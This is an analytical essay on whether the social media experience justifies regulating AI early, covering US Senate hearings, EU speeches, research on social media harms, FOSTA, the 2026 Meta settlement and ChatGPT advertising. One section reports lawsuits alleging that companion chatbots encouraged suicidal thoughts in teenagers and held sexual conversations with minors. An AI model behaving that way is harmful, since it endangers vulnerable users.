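# The social media analogy in the case for regulating AI early

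## What the argument says and who made it

The lateness argument holds that governments should regulate artificial intelligence early because they regulated social media too late. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware gave its best-known form on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He warned that Congress must not be "as late to responsibly regulating generative AI" as it had been with social media, according to the committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Generative AI systems produce text, images or sound on request. One example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than six months before the hearing. Coons also gave a reason that does not depend on the comparison, saying that the consequences of the new technology, good and bad, would be larger "by orders of magnitude". Members of the European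 Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, made similar statements in 2024.

The senators were talking about Section 230, a provision that Congress passed in 1996 and that generally shields online services from liability for content their users post. Senator Lindsey Graham explained it to the witnesses by comparing an online service to a company that puts up a billboard with slander on it. You can sue the person who slanders you, he said, but Congress decided that you cannot sue the company, because it wanted the internet to flourish. Graham then described the harm he thought this caused. A mother reports three times that bullies are using an app against her child. The company's terms of use promise to prevent bullying, but it never answers. The child kills herself, and the mother cannot sue the company.

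Apart from the shield, little federal law governed social media. One statute protected children's data online, but by 2023 Congress had passed no general privacy law and no general law on how platforms must treat their users. The Kids Online Safety Act, sponsored by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, was still a bill. It would have required platforms to take reasonable steps against certain harms to minors, including bullying and the promotion of suicide, and to provide safety settings for children and tools for their parents. A week before the hearing, the Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children on social media. Its chair, Dick Durbin, said the subject had needed attention for almost two decades.

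### What the senators thought had gone wrong

Several senators said at the hearing that Congress had failed on social media, but they did not all mean the same thing.

Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, opened by playing a recording in a clone of his own voice. ChatGPT had written the words, which began with a complaint about what happens when technology "outpaces regulation". In his own voice, Blumenthal said that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and "failed to seize that moment", and that predators and toxic content now endangered children as a result. Here he faulted Congress for not passing a law. A little later he cited an existing law, Section 230, as an example of the past mistakes Congress should not repeat, and said that AI companies should be liable when they cause harm.

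The two complaints do not fit together easily. Congress passed Section 230 eight years before Facebook existed, so it acted early and, in Blumenthal's view, chose the wrong rule. Durbin's account makes the complaints more consistent. He said the government's inclination with online platforms was to get out of the way of a new industry and give it "some breathing space and see what happens". He was unhappy with the results, which he said included child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. On this account, Congress was late to revise a rule rather than late to write one, because it left in place a shield that may have suited the industry only when it was new.

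Durbin also observed that the Senate's founders designed it to slow things down, and that its record on rapid technological change is humbling. The other speakers did not take up this point. If the Senate's design caused the delay, resolving to act faster next time will not remove the cause.

Coons saw ignorance as part of the problem. He said social media had done serious harms "that we don't fully understand", and that Congress had struggled even to open up the platforms' algorithms. He was sponsoring a bill with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Bill Cassidy to give researchers access to platform data. He also said that Congress had failed on data privacy, and that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers. The limited understanding of the harms is a good reason to want data access early, but it also makes it hard to say how much damage some other early law would have prevented.

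Cory Booker and Peter Welch regretted that social media had no dedicated regulator. Booker compared AI with the automobile, for which the United States has several federal agencies, and said that the failure to do anything similar for social media had been "very destructive". Welch, who had served in the House before the Senate, went further. He had concluded that Congress cannot keep up with the speed of technology, and he wanted a standing commission for both social media and AI, modeled on the bodies Congress once set up for railroads and Wall Street. If he is right, a good social media law passed in 2010, for example, would have helped only for a while.

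Alex Padilla blamed social media companies for spending too little on moderating content in languages other than English, and he feared that AI developers would do the same.

Gary Marcus, a witness and emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, offered a mechanism, which the senators' versions mostly lacked. "We acted too slowly with social media," he said, and many unfortunate decisions "got locked in". This is usually called entrenchment, the process by which a technology, its business model and its users' habits become hard to change. Entrenchment strengthens the argument because people suffer harm while lawmakers wait, and the eventual remedy is also harder to carry out or less effective. Marcus did not say which decisions he meant. Senator Jon Ossoff came nearest to an example when he described companies that earn money from screen time and therefore design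 their products to hold the attention of every user, including children.

The senators disagreed about the failure, so they drew different lessons for AI, and Coons's warning alone does not settle which remedy to choose. Graham listed statutes, lawsuits and agencies as three ways to protect consumers from a product, and wanted an agency that could license AI developers and revoke those licenses. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, replied in effect that industries capture the agencies that are supposed to watch them. He preferred to let injured people sue. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, was open to an agency but warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" one without money and expertise. Marcus asked for a safety review before a company releases a product to 100 million people, and for an agency that could recall the product afterwards. OpenAI's chief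 executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing but objected that AI is "not social media".

### The argument later in 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley held two more hearings that bear on the argument, and their language grew stronger. On 25 July, Blumenthal said that the mistake on social media "was to delay and disregard the dangers", accusing Congress of inattention as well as slowness (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). At the same hearing, Klobuchar was more forgiving of Congress's early decisions. She said Congress had done some things "for maybe good reasons at the time", including Section 230, and then had done nothing more.

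In July, Hawley complained that Congress lacked the will to act. He named Google, Microsoft and Meta, and said the companies now building or funding AI were the ones Congress had failed to restrain before. In his time in the Senate, he said, he had heard a lot of talk about them but had seen no serious bill reach the floor. This is a bleaker diagnosis than Durbin's, because lawmakers who were waiting to see what happened can learn from the result, but that won't be enough to move those who already knew and still did not vote.

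In his much-quoted remark of 12 September, Hawley said that Congress had "basically outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world" thirty years earlier, and that the result had been "nearly an unmitigated disaster". Retellings tend to omit the "nearly", which appears in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). Thirty years is an overestimate, since Section 230 was only 27 years old and the social media giants were younger. Hawley went on to accuse the companies of experimenting on children, damaging their mental health and interfering in elections, but his opening statement offered no evidence for these causal claims.

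At the same hearing, Blumenthal said that if Congress let "this horse get out of the barn", AI would be even harder to contain than social media. By then the two senators had published a framework for an AI law. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, endorsed it and urged Congress to learn from the world's experience with social media. His agreement is a little surprising because Microsoft was on Hawley's July list, but he went beyond a general welcome for rules and supported licenses and an independent agency. But William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that the genie was out of the bottle and that developers had already published AI algorithms widely.

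### The Commission's version

In Europe, the call to regulate AI quickly came before the comparison with social media. On 8 May 2023 Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice president who oversaw digital policy and competition, told reporters in Berlin that there was "no time to waste" in passing AI rules, according to The Star's *'No time to waste' on AI law, says EU's Vestager* (2023). The Commission had proposed those rules two years before, and she was talking about the bill's slow progress. That December, in the week after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the European policy analyst Georg Riekeles told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Europe's two main platform laws were "formidable" but "coming 10 years late", according to openparliament.ca, a site that publishes Canada's parliamentary proceedings. Riekeles spoke as an outside witness, not for the Commission.

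The two laws he meant were the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and Digital Markets Act. The DSA, a 2022 law, requires online platforms to address illegal content and other risks, explain how their recommender systems choose what people see, label political advertising and protect minors. The Digital Markets Act limits what dominant platforms may do to their competitors.

Vestager made the lateness argument in full at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on 9 April 2024, in *Speech by Executive Vice President Vestager on technology and politics* (Vestager, 2024). After describing these laws, she conceded, "I think we probably came to this problem too late." She said Europe was now trying to reverse harms that had "become entrenched" and did not want to make the same mistake with AI: "This time, we acted early on."

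Vestager and Coons meant different things by "late". Coons meant that Congress still had no law. The EU already had the DSA and a general privacy law in force since 2018, but Vestager regretted that the rules had arrived after the harm had set in. She was also defending a decision, since the European Parliament had passed the AI Act a month earlier, while Coons was asking for one. A liability shield can't be Europe's mistake in quite the way that Blumenthal thought it was America's, because the EU chose to keep a shield of its own. Vestager said that the DSA makes platforms "legally responsible for the content they help spread", which is easy to misread. The law's lead negotiator was more exact in CSIS's *EU's Perspective on Digital Regulations*, an event at a Washington think tank, saying that a platform is not liable for what users post but is accountable for how it uses their posts.

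A second Commission speech followed in San Francisco on 31 May 2024. IEU Monitoring (2024), which republished the text, does not name the speaker, but it was almost certainly Věra Jourová, another vice president. The speaker mentions being on a "democracy tour", and Swift (2024), in *US social media giants making progress on DSA*, reported that Jourová had spent that week on a "democracy tour" of Silicon Valley. The speaker said that ten years of dealing with technology companies had shown that they were slow to recognize their duty to uphold democratic principles, so the EU had "helped them" with the DSA and a code against disinformation. The speaker added, "With AI, we cannot afford to wait so long." On this account, Europe's mistake was waiting for companies to reform themselves.

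The Commission's competition officials also made a version of the argument, about market power. In a speech on 19 February 2024, *Making Artificial Intelligence Available to All* (European Commission, 2024), Competition Commissioner Vestager said that the need to act on digital markets had become clear only around 2014. Unless Europe moved soon on AI, she said, it would be "once again, chasing solutions to problems we did not anticipate". Yet she doubted that AI would repeat the history of the early web, because large companies already held strong positions in the markets it would affect, so part of her case for acting quickly rests on a difference between AI and the early web. In another Commission speech, given on 28 June and republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), the speaker called social networks "almost monopolized" and asked Europe not to repeat the same mistakes. Booker and Blumenthal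 had raised the same worry at the first Senate hearing.

Not everyone who cites past mistakes is making the lateness argument. Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner in the Commission that took office in December 2024, also said that the EU "cannot afford to repeat the same mistakes with AI". Agence Europe's *Valdis Dombrovskis warns that EU must "catch up" on artificial intelligence* makes clear that he meant Europe's failure to get the full productivity gains of the internet, and that his lesson was to adopt the technology faster.

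### The argument in four premises

None of these speakers set the argument out step by step, and they relied on different parts of it. Nearly all of them made the historical claim that the rules came late. That claim alone doesn't support regulating AI early, because if a rule would have done no good in 2010, nothing was lost by adopting it in 2022 instead. The argument also needs the counterfactual claim that earlier rules would have prevented much of the harm. The senators mostly took this for granted.

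Senators gave two reasons for applying the lesson of social media to AI. Blumenthal and Hawley relied on the similarity between the two, Blumenthal when he said that Congress faced the same choice again and Hawley when he pointed to the same companies. Coons relied on the stakes. These reasons are separate, since a technology could be far more consequential than social media and resemble it very little.

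Last comes a claim about cost, for which Marcus's locked-in decisions and Vestager's entrenched harms provide the main support. Welch saw that early action has costs too, and asked the witnesses what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman said that it might slow American industry and let China move ahead. Marcus feared rules so burdensome that only the largest companies could comply. The argument needs such costs to be smaller than the cost of delay. Written out, it runs:

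1. Rules for social media came too late.
2. Earlier rules would have prevented much of the harm.
3. AI is like social media in the respects that matter, or its stakes are higher.
4. Acting early on AI costs less than waiting.

Conclusion: governments should act early on AI.

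## Was social media regulated too late, and would earlier rules have helped?

Lawmakers wrote rules for the internet before any large social network existed. The laws that came late were the ones aimed at the networks themselves. In the table below, the user figures for 2004, 2012 and 2024 come from ITIF's *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?*, a January 2025 essay from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The 2022 figure comes from a history of EU policy by Nieminen, Padovani and Sousa (2023), *Why Has the EU Been Late in Regulating Social Media Platforms?*

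| Year | Platforms | Main laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | | Section 230 (US) |
| 1998 | | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (US) |
| 2000 | | Electronic commerce directive (EU) |
| 2004 | Facebook starts; MySpace reaches 1 million monthly users | |
| 2012 | Facebook reaches 1 billion monthly users | |
| 2018 | | General privacy law takes effect (EU); FOSTA, on online sex trafficking (US) |
| 2022 | Facebook has over 2.9 billion users | Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act (EU) |
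| 2024 | More than half the world's population uses social media | |

The EU adopted its main platform laws ten years after Facebook reached a billion users, and Congress had passed nothing equivalent by the 2023 hearings. The first premise is true if "too late" means that the platforms became enormous before anyone wrote general duties for them. But people who say regulation came too late may mean any of three failures, and each would have needed a different remedy.

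"Regulated too late" can mean that there were no rules at all, as with how recommendation algorithms work, researchers' access to data and, in the United States, general privacy.

Another criticism, which Blumenthal made of Section 230, is that a rule existed but was the wrong one. The EU's directive of 2000 also shielded hosting services from liability. Most of the rules that legislatures wrote early were shields of this kind, whereas people who imagine an earlier rule tend to imagine a present-day rule adopted sooner.

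The third is that there was a suitable rule and nobody enforced it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bars children under 13, but some register with false birth dates. In June 2026 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Meta had not met the law's notice and consent requirements, if the law applied to it, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The ruling came 28 years after Congress passed the law. Whether the law applied was unsettled because, for a service aimed at a general audience, the duty depends on the company knowing that a user is a child, and Meta disputed what it knew. So the problem was partly how the law was drafted. Still, where the problem was enforcement,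 another law passed in 2008 might also have gone unenforced.

### Why Europe was late

European countries had not been slow to regulate earlier media. As Nieminen and colleagues recount, most of them ran telephones and broadcasting as state monopolies until around 1990, so they could fit each technology to their own ideas of privacy and public service. The internet reached Europe more or less finished, after decades of US government funding, when European governments were losing faith in state-led industry. A European Commission white paper proposed a European information network in 1993, but a high-level group soon recommended liberalizing telecommunications and letting private companies lead, and its view prevailed.

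Interactive services such as Facebook appeared around 2004, a bad time for the EU, which was taking in ten new members and trying to agree on a constitution that French and Dutch voters later rejected. In the following years, rivalry among member states and a lack of coordination inside the Commission produced a patchwork of amendments to older laws. The biggest platforms were also American, so the EU did not control their home law.

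Nieminen and colleagues present this as an interpretation of history, and they don't think any one cause explains the delay. The jurisdictional cause looks the weakest, since by their own account the EU's general privacy law changed how American platforms behave. They take this as proof that regulation is possible where there is political will. Georg Riekeles, the policy analyst who called the EU's platform laws ten years late, put more weight on lawmakers' beliefs. In his testimony on openparliament.ca, he blamed an ideology that had convinced them they "could live by a self-regulatory model".

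If that is right, it is a problem for the second premise. Lawmakers who trusted self-regulation in 2004 would probably have written that trust into any law they passed. To pass something like the Digital Services Act in 2008, they would have had to hold different beliefs as well as act earlier.

### Could anyone have agreed on a better rule?

This difficulty is central to ITIF's critique. ITIF says the lateness argument assumes that early regulation would have led to a better online world, but people disagree about what a better one would be. Some want platforms to remove more controversial content and others want them to remove less. Banning the use of personal data for targeted advertising would protect privacy, but users might have to pay for a subscription. Keeping children off social media might protect them but also deprive them of friendships and educational opportunities.

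This is a good objection to any law that has to take a side in those disputes, but a much weaker one to narrower duties. People who think Facebook deletes too much and people who think it deletes too little both need to know what it deletes. A duty to publish that information, or to open data to independent researchers as Coons's bill proposed, would have served both groups. The benefit would have been smaller than the senators had in mind, since such a duty would not have prevented much harm by itself, but lawmakers would have learned sooner which harms were real.

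ITIF next argues that people who share a goal still fight over the means. Its example is privacy, where Congress has been stuck on whether individuals may sue, whether federal law should override state laws, and whether companies must ask before collecting data or merely let people refuse. But ITIF also says that Congress "should have passed a national privacy law years ago", which concedes the first premise for privacy and leaves a dispute about whether Congress could have done it. The EU settled comparable questions, so disagreement about means doesn't always prevent legislation. Resolving it does take time, and the European law took effect fourteen years after Facebook started.

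Lastly, ITIF argues that rules go wrong even when everyone agrees on them. More liability for platforms would lead them to censor more, and age checks carry risks to privacy and free speech. ITIF also asks how policymakers could have agreed on the best rules twenty years ago, when they knew less, if they can't agree now. The reply is that time alone doesn't provide the missing knowledge. Much of what outsiders needed to know was inside the companies, and an early reporting duty was one way to get it out. ITIF suggests that companies learned from their mistakes and improved, but the companies themselves were the ones describing the improvements. At a trial in August 2026, state attorneys general accused the head of Instagram of promoting a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app even though very few of them used it, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement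 in child safety trial* (2026).

### What harm was there to prevent?

The second premise also requires that the harm was large enough to be worth preventing and that a rule would have addressed it. There is decent evidence on the size of the harm, but surprisingly little on whether a rule would have addressed it.

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, which created a natural experiment. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of student health, and compared changes at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at those still waiting. They found that its arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The most likely reason they found was that students compared themselves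 unfavorably with others.

That is strong evidence of harm, but most of the rules people now wish they had adopted would have been poorly suited to preventing it. Facebook had no "like" button in those years, and no news feed until September 2006. A 2008 law on recommendation algorithms would have come after this harm and would not have addressed its cause. A law protecting children would not have covered college students. Section 230 reform might not have helped either, since the posts that made students feel worse were mostly lawful pictures of other people having a good time.

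The evidence on teenagers is less clear. A National Academies committee reviewed the research in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. Much of that research is correlational, and the finding does not rule out serious harm to some teenagers. The committee still wanted researchers to have better access to platform data, which lends some support to requiring transparency before harm is proven.

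In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid users to deactivate one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, those who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations relative to people who left for only the first week, and those who left Instagram improved by 0.041. If quitting has such small effects on the average adult, a rule that only adjusts the product will probably do less, although a rule that changed everyone's behavior at once could do more than one person quitting alone.

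On politics, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, came close to testing an actual regulation. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), they replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months around the same election. More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes, including polarization, did not measurably change. Critics later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the ordinary algorithm may have been worse than the one tested.

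A newer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gives some reason to think that an early rule requiring a chronological feed could have made a difference. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but moving people the other way did not shift them back. The algorithm had led users to follow activist accounts, and they kept following them after it was gone. This is a small-scale example of entrenchment and the best experimental support for the claim that the same rule can work early and fail late, but the experiment covered one platform for seven weeks and found no significant effect on hostility between parties.

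So the evidence supports a modest version of the second premise. Social media harmed some people early, and some of its effects may be hard to reverse. None of these studies shows that a rule available in 2008 would have prevented the harm, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's result suggests that several popular proposals would not have.

### FOSTA, a rule that missed

Congress removed part of Section 230's liability shield once, in 2018, through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA. The law also made it a federal crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote prostitution, set heavier penalties for platforms that recklessly contributed to sex trafficking, and allowed people injured by aggravated violations to sue.

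Prosecutors hardly used FOSTA's new criminal provision. The Government Accountability Office counted one criminal case under it by March 2021 (*Sex Trafficking*, 2021). Nobody had obtained restitution or damages under it, and a court had dismissed the one civil suit that partly relied on it. Justice Department officials explained that the law was new and older laws had served them well. From 2014 through 2020, they brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such platforms, mostly under racketeering and money-laundering statutes. Federal authorities had also seized Backpage, the largest platform in the market, five days before FOSTA became law.

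After April 2018 many platforms moved overseas, and buyers and sellers spread across competing sites, which made evidence harder to gather. GAO cautions that nobody can separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the Backpage seizure. *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (Goldman, 2022) reports a similar finding by Helen Zeng, Brett Danaher and Michael Smith, who found that the number of commercial sex advertisements fell and then recovered, largely on offshore sites that still reached American customers.

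FOSTA harmed some people it was not meant to punish. Websites closed whole sections and deleted accounts, including those of people doing legal work in the adult industry. A letter from the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren cites a 2024 survey of 440 sex workers, almost 80 percent of whom had lost accounts. The law review article *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) describes the law's effects outside the courts as far larger than its legal effects. The removals fit ITIF's prediction that, under liability rules, companies that fear lawsuits will remove lawful material to be safe.

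FOSTA is less helpful to ITIF on the question of timing. Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and the trade moved to Backpage. Lawmakers therefore had eight years before passing FOSTA to learn that closing one site sends business to another, yet the law still did not work as intended. This is a reason not to assume that a late rule will be better informed, or to think it obvious that weakening Section 230 in 2008 would have made people safer.

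### What late correction achieved in 2026

On 26 August 2026, Meta settled with a bipartisan coalition of 51 attorneys general from states and territories. The coalition had accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep children hooked, hiding the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day, in the second week of the trial. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

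According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the settlement gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide "like" counts from minors, remove cosmetic-surgery filters and offer a feed without algorithmic personalization. It must also check ages more reliably and give an independent auditor wide access to information.

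Twenty-two years after Facebook started, Meta agreed to change some central features within months, which counts against a strong version of the entrenchment claim. The states also relied on existing laws, suing under consumer protection laws and the 1998 children's privacy act. Their case concerned Meta's own designs and statements, and Section 230 did not stop it from reaching trial. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told Michigan Public that some of the changes would have been hard to obtain through legislation.

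The $17 billion settlement is less impressive than it looks. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta will pay over ten years, and that about $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying the same amount between them. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* gives the total as $12.19 billion, apparently leaving out the conditional part. Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025, and its profit in one recent quarter was about $16 billion.

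A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. Meta's limits tighten to one hour a day and a longer nighttime restriction only if its rivals accept similar terms, and Meta said that success depended on this. A statute could have bound all of the companies. The Daily Journal reports that Gonzalez Rogers doubted the conditional payments would ever fall due, and worried about ways around the controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them.

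In 2021, newspapers reported on Meta's internal research about harm to teenagers. The states sued in 2023, and the first protections under the settlement came due only after August 2026. By then, someone who joined Instagram at 13 when it opened in 2010 was about 29, so the settlement came too late to protect that person as a teenager. It does leave individuals and families free to pursue their own claims, and thousands of cases against social media companies are still going through the courts.

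## Is AI like social media in the ways that matter?

The similarities between AI and social media that matter here are those that make harm harder to undo the longer lawmakers wait, because the argument is that governments should act early.

Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared the two technologies on 21 features and found that they match on 12. Several of the matches, such as working at a distance and responding almost instantly, are also true of telephones and have no bearing on whether to delay regulation. Other matches are more relevant. Both technologies record what people do and learn their preferences, which can make a service hard to leave. Outsiders also can't see how either one reaches its decisions, so harm may go unnoticed for years. The important mismatch is that social media connects its users to each other and generative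 AI usually doesn't.

Appel calls the analogy imperfect and draws a more modest conclusion from it than the senators did. The paper is about content moderation, which means deciding what a service will and won't show. Appel argues that AI companies face accusations of bias and secrecy that social media companies faced before them, so they can borrow remedies such as access for researchers. They have been slow to do so. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, noted that Meta's published use policy for its AI ran to just over three pages, while its standards for social media ran to about 80. Both writers sit on the board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Their criticism is fair, but Meta can lengthen a policy whenever it likes, so this similarity is a better reason to copy good rules than to regulate early.

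### Five attributes in common

In March 2024, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier wrote in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* that AI shares five attributes through which social media had harmed society: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. They said none of these is bad in itself.

Lock-in bears most directly on whether regulation can wait. It is hard to leave Facebook if all your friends are there, because everyone would have to move at once. Sanders and Schneier expect people to stay with a personal AI assistant because it has learned so much about their lives that they won't want to start again with a competitor. But each user can leave an assistant without waiting for others to move. If people stay because of their stored data, a law that lets them take it elsewhere might work almost as well in ten years as it would now. Such a law would not help the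 people Sanders and Schneier mention who treat a chatbot as a friend or a therapist, since they can't transfer that relationship to another company's product.

Virality is the weakest of the five parallels. Sanders and Schneier cite researchers at Indiana University who found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to be using ChatGPT. AI made the posts easier to write, but they still could not reach anyone without Twitter, so a rule against this harm could apply just as well to Twitter as to AI.

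Sanders and Schneier link advertising to surveillance. Early websites had no easy way to collect small payments, so they sold ads, then gathered personal data to make the ads worth more. Sanders and Schneier predicted that AI companies would face pressure to put ads into conversations, where people would struggle to tell honest advice from a paid recommendation. The longer regulation is delayed, the more a company that has built its business on ads has to lose from it. Monopolization adds to the problem, since dominant companies can spend their wealth on blocking laws.

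### Altman's differences, three years later

Before Altman testified in May 2023, Klobuchar's staff asked ChatGPT to draft a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and the draft directed voters to a made-up address. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Altman answers that ChatGPT is a "single-player experience", in which one person uses it to write something, can check or change the result, and then has to spread it by other means. He told Hawley that OpenAI had no advertising business, which was true at the time, and was not building profiles of its users, and he told Ossoff that the company tried not to design for maximum engagement.

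Altman explained that last point by saying that OpenAI was so short of the chips that run its models that "the less people use our products, the better". This was candid but not very reassuring, because the reason would no longer apply if OpenAI got enough chips. Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads, and Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never."

OpenAI announced its plan to put ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), and began showing them to some American adults on 9 February, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, the company reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which OpenAI published in October, reports a total of 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and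 over 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. The ads appear on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026), and the company is also testing AI representatives for individual brands.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it labels ads and keeps them separate, and that it does not show advertisers people's conversations. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." If it keeps these promises, users will not face the disguised recommendations that Sanders and Schneier feared. Their prediction about surveillance has come closer to being right. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a language model to infer what a person wants from several turns of conversation and to choose ads accordingly. OpenAI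 therefore makes money from reading conversations, even though advertisers don't see them.

The advertising difference has narrowed a great deal but hasn't disappeared. OpenAI also sells subscriptions and business services, and $1 billion is about half a percent of what Meta took in during 2025. This is the best support the social media comparison gives to early action. A limit on how chatbots may use conversations to sell things would cost OpenAI little today, but much more if ads came to pay for most of the service.

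The "single-player" difference has narrowed less, because most chatbot conversations still involve only one person. The harm that families now blame on chatbots did not require other users. But in September 2025 Meta and OpenAI both launched feeds of short AI-generated videos that people could scroll through and share. Endless content was one of the features that Appel had found in social media but not in generative AI.

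### Companion chatbots and the lawsuits

A companion chatbot plays a character and keeps up a relationship with the user. By mid-October 2025, families of teenagers had filed six lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes such chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). The families alleged that the companies had designed their chatbots to be addictive, and that the chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts and held sexual conversations with minors. One suit concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot. On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general announced a suit against OpenAI and Altman.

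These claims resemble those of state attorneys general against Meta, especially on addictive design. In 2023 Ossoff warned Altman to get "way ahead of this issue" of children's safety, because he had seen what companies did when their revenue depended on screen time. Altman agreed with him, though OpenAI had no such revenue then. A chatbot can evidently attract this kind of lawsuit without an advertising business or a network of friends, so the differences Altman listed were poor evidence that children would be safe.

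Nobody has yet shown how much of the harm the chatbots caused. AEI, a Washington think tank, points out that many factors influence a suicide and that courts will have to decide causation case by case. Character.AI and its partner Google settled the Florida family's suit and similar ones in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, so those suits leave the legal questions open.

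### Who is liable for what a chatbot writes

When Graham told the 2023 witnesses about the mother who could not sue, Marcus replied that there was a "fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content". A chatbot learns to write from other people's text but composes its own answers, so on the most natural reading, Section 230's protection from liability for users' posts does not cover them. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming it did.

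Lawyers mostly agree with Marcus, according to Carozza and Nossel, but Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court had yet ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. In the Florida case, Judge Anne Conway let the family's product liability claims proceed by treating Character.AI's model as a product. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* says that the ruling did not address Section 230, although Best Law Firms describes it as rejecting Section 230 immunity. The bigger obstacle for the family was free speech. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. AEI's writer thinks the First Amendment does protect it, which would defeat most such claims.

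OpenAI has avoided testing whether Section 230 protects it from liability for ChatGPT's output. The radio host Mark Walters sued the company for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* reports that OpenAI defended itself under ordinary defamation law instead of invoking Section 230, and suggests that it saw no reason to risk an unfavorable precedent. OpenAI won in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact. A company can therefore win without Section 230 immunity, but it has to defend its conduct.

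A court in Munich has gone further under German law. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims In Its AI Overviews* (Moody, 2026) reports that the court held Google's AI-written search summaries to be Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction against the company after the summaries falsely connected two publishers to scams. None of the pages that the summaries linked to made those connections, so the case is a very clear example of Marcus's distinction.

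This difference undercuts one version of the lateness argument. Blumenthal and Graham complained mainly that Congress had given social media legal protection and left it in place. Congress has given chatbots no such protection, and if Marcus is right about Section 230, lawmakers can avoid repeating that mistake by doing nothing. The two industries are also closer in law than they were in 2023, mostly because social media's protection has shrunk. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and does not spare companies from being sued, as Masnick recounts with dismay in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230* (2026).

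### The Commission's differences

The San Francisco speech that IEU Monitoring republished lists three ways in which AI in 2024 differed from the web of the 2000s. Powerful companies were leading the change, almost everyone knew it would be important, and newcomers needed enormous amounts of data and storage. The speaker could not picture "a kid with a vision" challenging Microsoft and OpenAI.

Vestager had made the same points in Brussels that February, and the European Commission's text includes her reasons for thinking they mattered. She said the first wave of web companies was good for competition and the problems came later. If AI were following the same course, the right response would be to "phase in competition control gradually" as the market grew. Her doubts about the likeness to social media were therefore a reason to act sooner on market power.

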